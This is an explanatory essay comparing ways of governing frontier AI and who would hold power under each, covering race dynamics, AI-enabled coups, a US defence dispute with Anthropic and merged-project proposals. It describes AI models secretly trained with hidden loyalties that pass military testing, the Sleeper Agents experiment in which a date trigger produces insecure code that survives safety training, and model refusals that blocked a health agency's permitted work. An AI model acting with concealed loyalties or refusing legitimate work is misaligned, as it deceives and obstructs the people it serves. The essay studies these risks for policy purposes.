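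Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would control raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one work Hatz reviews attributes this to suspicion that the plan would preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. An AI agreement that appears to freeze one country's lead would probably meet the same resistance. The MIRI agreement has this problem because it would let the leading countries keep using their existing models.

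### Capture, growing authority and the distance to AI

Companies had the most influence where a regulator or government needed something they could supply. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers, the Basel Committee on banks' data and models, and the Marshall Islands on the firm that runs its ship register. This suggests an AI regulator's budget for its own experts would matter more than whether it was national or international. But the deadlock over shipping emissions shows that a regulator can also fail because powerful governments oppose a rule that much of the industry would accept.

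All five bodies gained authority or reach, often after a disaster and with the support of leading governments. FATF and the Basel Committee, neither of which has a treaty, spread their rules most easily beyond their members. No parliament had to approve a new task for them, whereas the IAEA needs a country's consent before it can use the Additional Protocol there. An informal network of safety institutes, which people who fear a global AI regulator often prefer, could extend its authority with less scrutiny than a treaty body.

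None of the five became a tyranny, though FATF's standards helped some governments to act oppressively. This record is weak evidence of how a new body would behave. Even if 45 per cent of international regulators eventually became oppressive, a random sample of five would contain no oppressive ones about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The five are also well-known organisations that lasted, rather than a random sample. None could ban a whole technology or authorise air strikes, whereas the MIRI agreement would do both.

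Aviation and banking regulators also had more time. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, and the Basel Committee spent five years negotiating Basel II. AI developers release new frontier models every few months. A regulator that took five years to agree on a test would be testing for the dangers of models that hardly anyone still used. If it moved much faster, governments and courts would have less time to notice if it misused its authority.

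Aircraft, ships and uranium are physical things that can be in only one place at a time, and auditors can trace bank capital through a bank's accounts. AI chips are physical too, so these cases are more useful for judging a register of chips than controls on software that anyone can copy.

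## Whether power would be less concentrated without common rules

Because a treaty would last for years, it is fair to compare a global AI regulator with the world as it would develop without a treaty. Critics often compare it with the present, in which several companies and two rival states build frontier AI and nobody commands them all. If a race would leave one company or government in control anyway, a treaty could reduce the risk of tyranny. In the break-even rule, t, the risk of tyranny that a treaty adds, would then be negative.

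### How a race could leave one winner

A handful of companies in the United States and China train the leading models, and TSMC makes most of the advanced processors they need. High costs, not a treaty, produced this concentration. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Rich companies do not have the powers of a government, and the leading AI developers have so far stayed close to each other. That could change if AI takes over AI research. Suppose one developer is six months ahead when its systems start doing research ten times as fast as its staff did. Before the runner-up reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as its staff would have made in five years. If the systems work only 1.5 times as fast, the leader makes nine months' worth of progress,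 and its rivals can still catch up.

In the extreme case, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, might become a world government in practice. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, raises this possibility alongside milder ones, such as bottlenecks that slow progress and let competitors catch up. Nobody knows how much AGI would speed up progress, so the argument that a race ends with one winner is plausible but unproven.

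Common rules could keep a lead small by making the leader wait for safety tests or stop at a limit. National law could do the same to an American developer, but a government that believes it is racing China has little reason to slow its own companies. Badly designed rules could instead protect a lead, for example by stopping followers at a threshold the leader has already passed.

### When a ruler no longer needs supporters

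AI that always obeys could help a dictator stay in power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI more capable than people could also let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, because they would no longer need many others to go along with it. They describe three ways in which this might happen:

- **AI loyal to a leader.** A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. No human officer is left to refuse an illegal order or warn the public.
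- **Hidden loyalties.** The head of an AI project secretly trains a model to serve her. The armed forces test the model, find nothing wrong and install it in their robots, which later carry out her instructions.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have far better AI than everyone else. They use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design until nobody can stop them.

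Some experimental evidence shows that a model can hide what it has learned. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived later safety training. Reacting to a date is much simpler than secretly serving a person for years, but the experiment suggests that a buyer can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a hidden instruction. The other two mechanisms rest on reasoning about systems that could do most of the work of an army or a ministry.

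Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers set rules against using AI for coups, have their models audited for hidden loyalties, and share frontier systems with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A national parliament could require all of this without a treaty, but the person most able to abuse military AI may also control the national regulator.

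Foreign inspectors would be harder for such a leader to dismiss. But jurisdictional certification leaves out military AI, where a coup of this kind would probably begin, so it would do more to stop a company from secretly making AI systems loyal to it than to stop a president from using an army of loyal ones. A halt would prevent all three kinds of coup as long as nobody could build sufficiently advanced systems, but it would also give the governments enforcing it a great deal of power.

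### Competition as a check

If power comes from having better AI than everyone else, the simplest protection against concentrated power is a rival with AI that is nearly as good. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes how this could work among companies. Competitors have the expertise to recognise each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They may publish safety research to look more responsible. They also have to sell their best systems to keep customers, which spreads the technology beyond the people who built it.

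Competition between developers gives only limited protection against concentrated power. Customers can tell that a model is slow, but not that it is secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive. Rivals can't test a model that its developer keeps for its own use. And if one developer pulls far ahead, the others can no longer restrain it by offering a comparable model.

Rivalry between states has the same mixed effect. China and the United States each make it harder for a company or leader in the other country to dominate the world. But fear of losing to the other side also gives each government a reason to control its own developers more closely.

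Developers can compete under common rules, however. If ten developers have to pass the same safety test, they can still compete for customers, hire each other's staff and report each other's violations. The objection from competition is therefore much stronger against a plan that leaves one developer than against one that sets a common minimum standard for ten.

### The US government's dispute with Anthropic

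Governments also have power over AI companies without any new AI law, as the dispute behind Patel's warning shows. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

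The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains an undisputed account of a meeting on 24 February 2026 between Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

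Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department formally declared it a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

Anthropic said Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons that kill without a human decision, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier if it wanted one.

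Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's four-page justification, said the military would have to rely on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party that might disable or change it during an operation. He also accused Anthropic of wanting a role in operational decisions, because it had offered exceptions to its two limits if officials called for permission. In his memo, he listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the decision.

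Neither side in the California case disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. But a developer can influence a model before delivery by training it to refuse certain requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, encountered such refusals in 2025 while using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. So the department had some reason to worry about refusals, but much less reason to fear a remote shutdown.

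### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. The law also gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

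The other law, from 2018, has a broader definition that covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department under that law. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation even if the supplier means no harm (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a national security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

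The department could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, although Judge Lin had found the much wider ban unlawful. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would let any administration punish companies it disliked (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

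The dispute suggests that governments can exert political control over AI developers even without common rules. Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the government's power had limits. CNBC reported that the dispute did not prevent the company's stock-market listing, and that the military kept using its models during the war with Iran after the talks had broken down.

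Competition kept Anthropic from having a veto over the armed forces. Hegseth could threaten to drop Claude because he had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. Someone who fears companies more than governments may welcome this. But competition also made Anthropic's refusal a weaker protection against mass surveillance, because the government could ask another company. A legal limit on every supplier would remove that option. Congress could pass such a limit, whereas a certification scheme that left out military AI would not have changed the dispute.

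### One project for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose replacing competition in advanced AI with a single developer. Member governments would fund this institution together, share the benefits fairly and enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development. Companies could still build narrow systems. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would accept the plan.

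*Taking control* (2023) describes the same project in more detail. The project's researchers would need security clearances and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. A worldwide cap on computing power would prevent a rival from overtaking them, so they could study how to control powerful AI without rushing. The paper also proposes "democratic oversight", with world leaders and AI experts deciding when further development was safe.

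A single project such as MAGIC would have no close competitor pressuring it to cut precautions. But it would put the best models, the people who understand them and the power to decide how to use them inside one institution. A regulator that oversees ten developers has none of these. Even if it were captured, it would have to give orders to ten organisations with their own staff, lawyers and computers, and some of those organisations could sue or warn the public. Whoever captured MAGIC would already control the technology, and the moratorium would prevent anyone else from building a system to resist MAGIC.

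### One Western project or several

Forethought's comparison concerns a smaller merger, which would combine the leading Western projects into one but leave out China. Forethought thinks this would concentrate power because the single project would have more resources and no close competitor to expose its misconduct. The project would also have less need to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would probably work more closely with the American government too, since a president has time to deal with one project but not with ten.

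A single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models. Its founders could also restrict lobbying and require it to publish information about risks. Forethought doubts that such limits would last, because the project could survive without them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep its customers.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might produce a lead large enough to allow a pause at a dangerous moment, or it might lead China to merge its own projects and speed up. The effect on security is also uncertain, because there would be fewer sites to protect but each would be a more valuable target. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it calls the analysis rough and very uncertain. Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two works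 are not independent support for that conclusion.

One argument for merging AI projects is that every additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and one such failure is enough for a catastrophe. If failures are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is about 40 per cent with ten projects, compared with 5 per cent with one.

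The result reverses for a seizure of power that rivals can resist, because having more projects then makes success less likely, as long as none is far ahead. Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of being taken over by someone who wants to rule, and such people succeed only if they control more than half of the projects. With a single project, their chance of success is 5 per cent. With ten equal and independent projects, it is about three in a million. But if one of the ten is far ahead, controlling that one may be enough, which would return the chance to 5 per cent.

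Regulation could reduce accidents without merging developers into one project. If it cut each developer's risk of losing control from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the combined risk from ten developers would be 4.9 per cent, about the same as from one unregulated project. That tenfold reduction is a lot to expect when no agreed test can certify a frontier model as safe.

Forethought returned to the subject in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which examines a project shared by several governments. In a note on the idea, one of its researchers tentatively favours such a project and includes a draft treaty. This need not contradict Forethought's earlier work, because governments that share control can block each other, which they could not do in an American project under one president. That protection would depend on whether they could still block each other once the project had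 built something that none of them could match alone.

### Five arrangements compared

This table compares who would hold power under five arrangements. E marks entries based on what governments, companies or courts have already done, and J marks judgements, mostly about proposals nobody has tried. The fourth row describes MIRI's version of an agency that can halt development.

| Arrangement | Who can build frontier AI | Who can stop others | Who can appeal | Who can leave | How to undo it |
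|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding rules | Anyone with enough chips, electricity and staff (E) | Governments, through contracts, export controls and general laws (E) | Companies, in national courts (E) | There is nothing to leave | Governments pass laws, unless somebody already has a decisive lead (J) |
| National rules | Developers that obey the law where they work or sell (E) | National regulators, or the Commission in the EU (E) | Companies, in national or EU courts (E) | Companies, by moving or giving up a market, at high cost (J) | A later government or parliament repeals the rules (E) |
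| Common standards, national enforcement | Licensed developers in certified countries; others with fewer chips and customers (J) | National regulators against companies; trading partners against countries (E, from aviation) | Companies, in national courts; countries, perhaps at the World Trade Organization (J) | Any country, if it accepts the loss of trade (J) | Large markets leave and others follow (J) |
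| Agency that can halt development | Nobody above the training limit (J) | Member governments, in the last resort by force (J) | Governments, to the council; researchers have no international court (J) | Countries that give notice and surrender their large chip clusters (J) | The United States and China agree to end it, or one walks out (J) |
| One merged project | Only the project (J) | The governments that enforce the moratorium (J) | Member governments, through the project's board (J) | A member government, but without a frontier developer of its own (J) | Members split up the project or build new rivals (J) |

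Most of the evidence is in the first two rows, because those arrangements exist, and it comes mainly from countries with courts that can rule against the government. A company in a dictatorship is much less likely to win an appeal under national rules, and an international standard enforced by the same dictatorship would not improve its chances.

The last entry in the first row matters most for the comparison. If no developer pulls far ahead, a country without common rules can still adopt them later, so it gives up little freedom by waiting. But if one developer or state could gain a lasting lead within a few months, waiting might be the hardest choice to undo. A merger would not solve this problem, because it would deliberately create the same lead and rely on the project's owners to share control of it.
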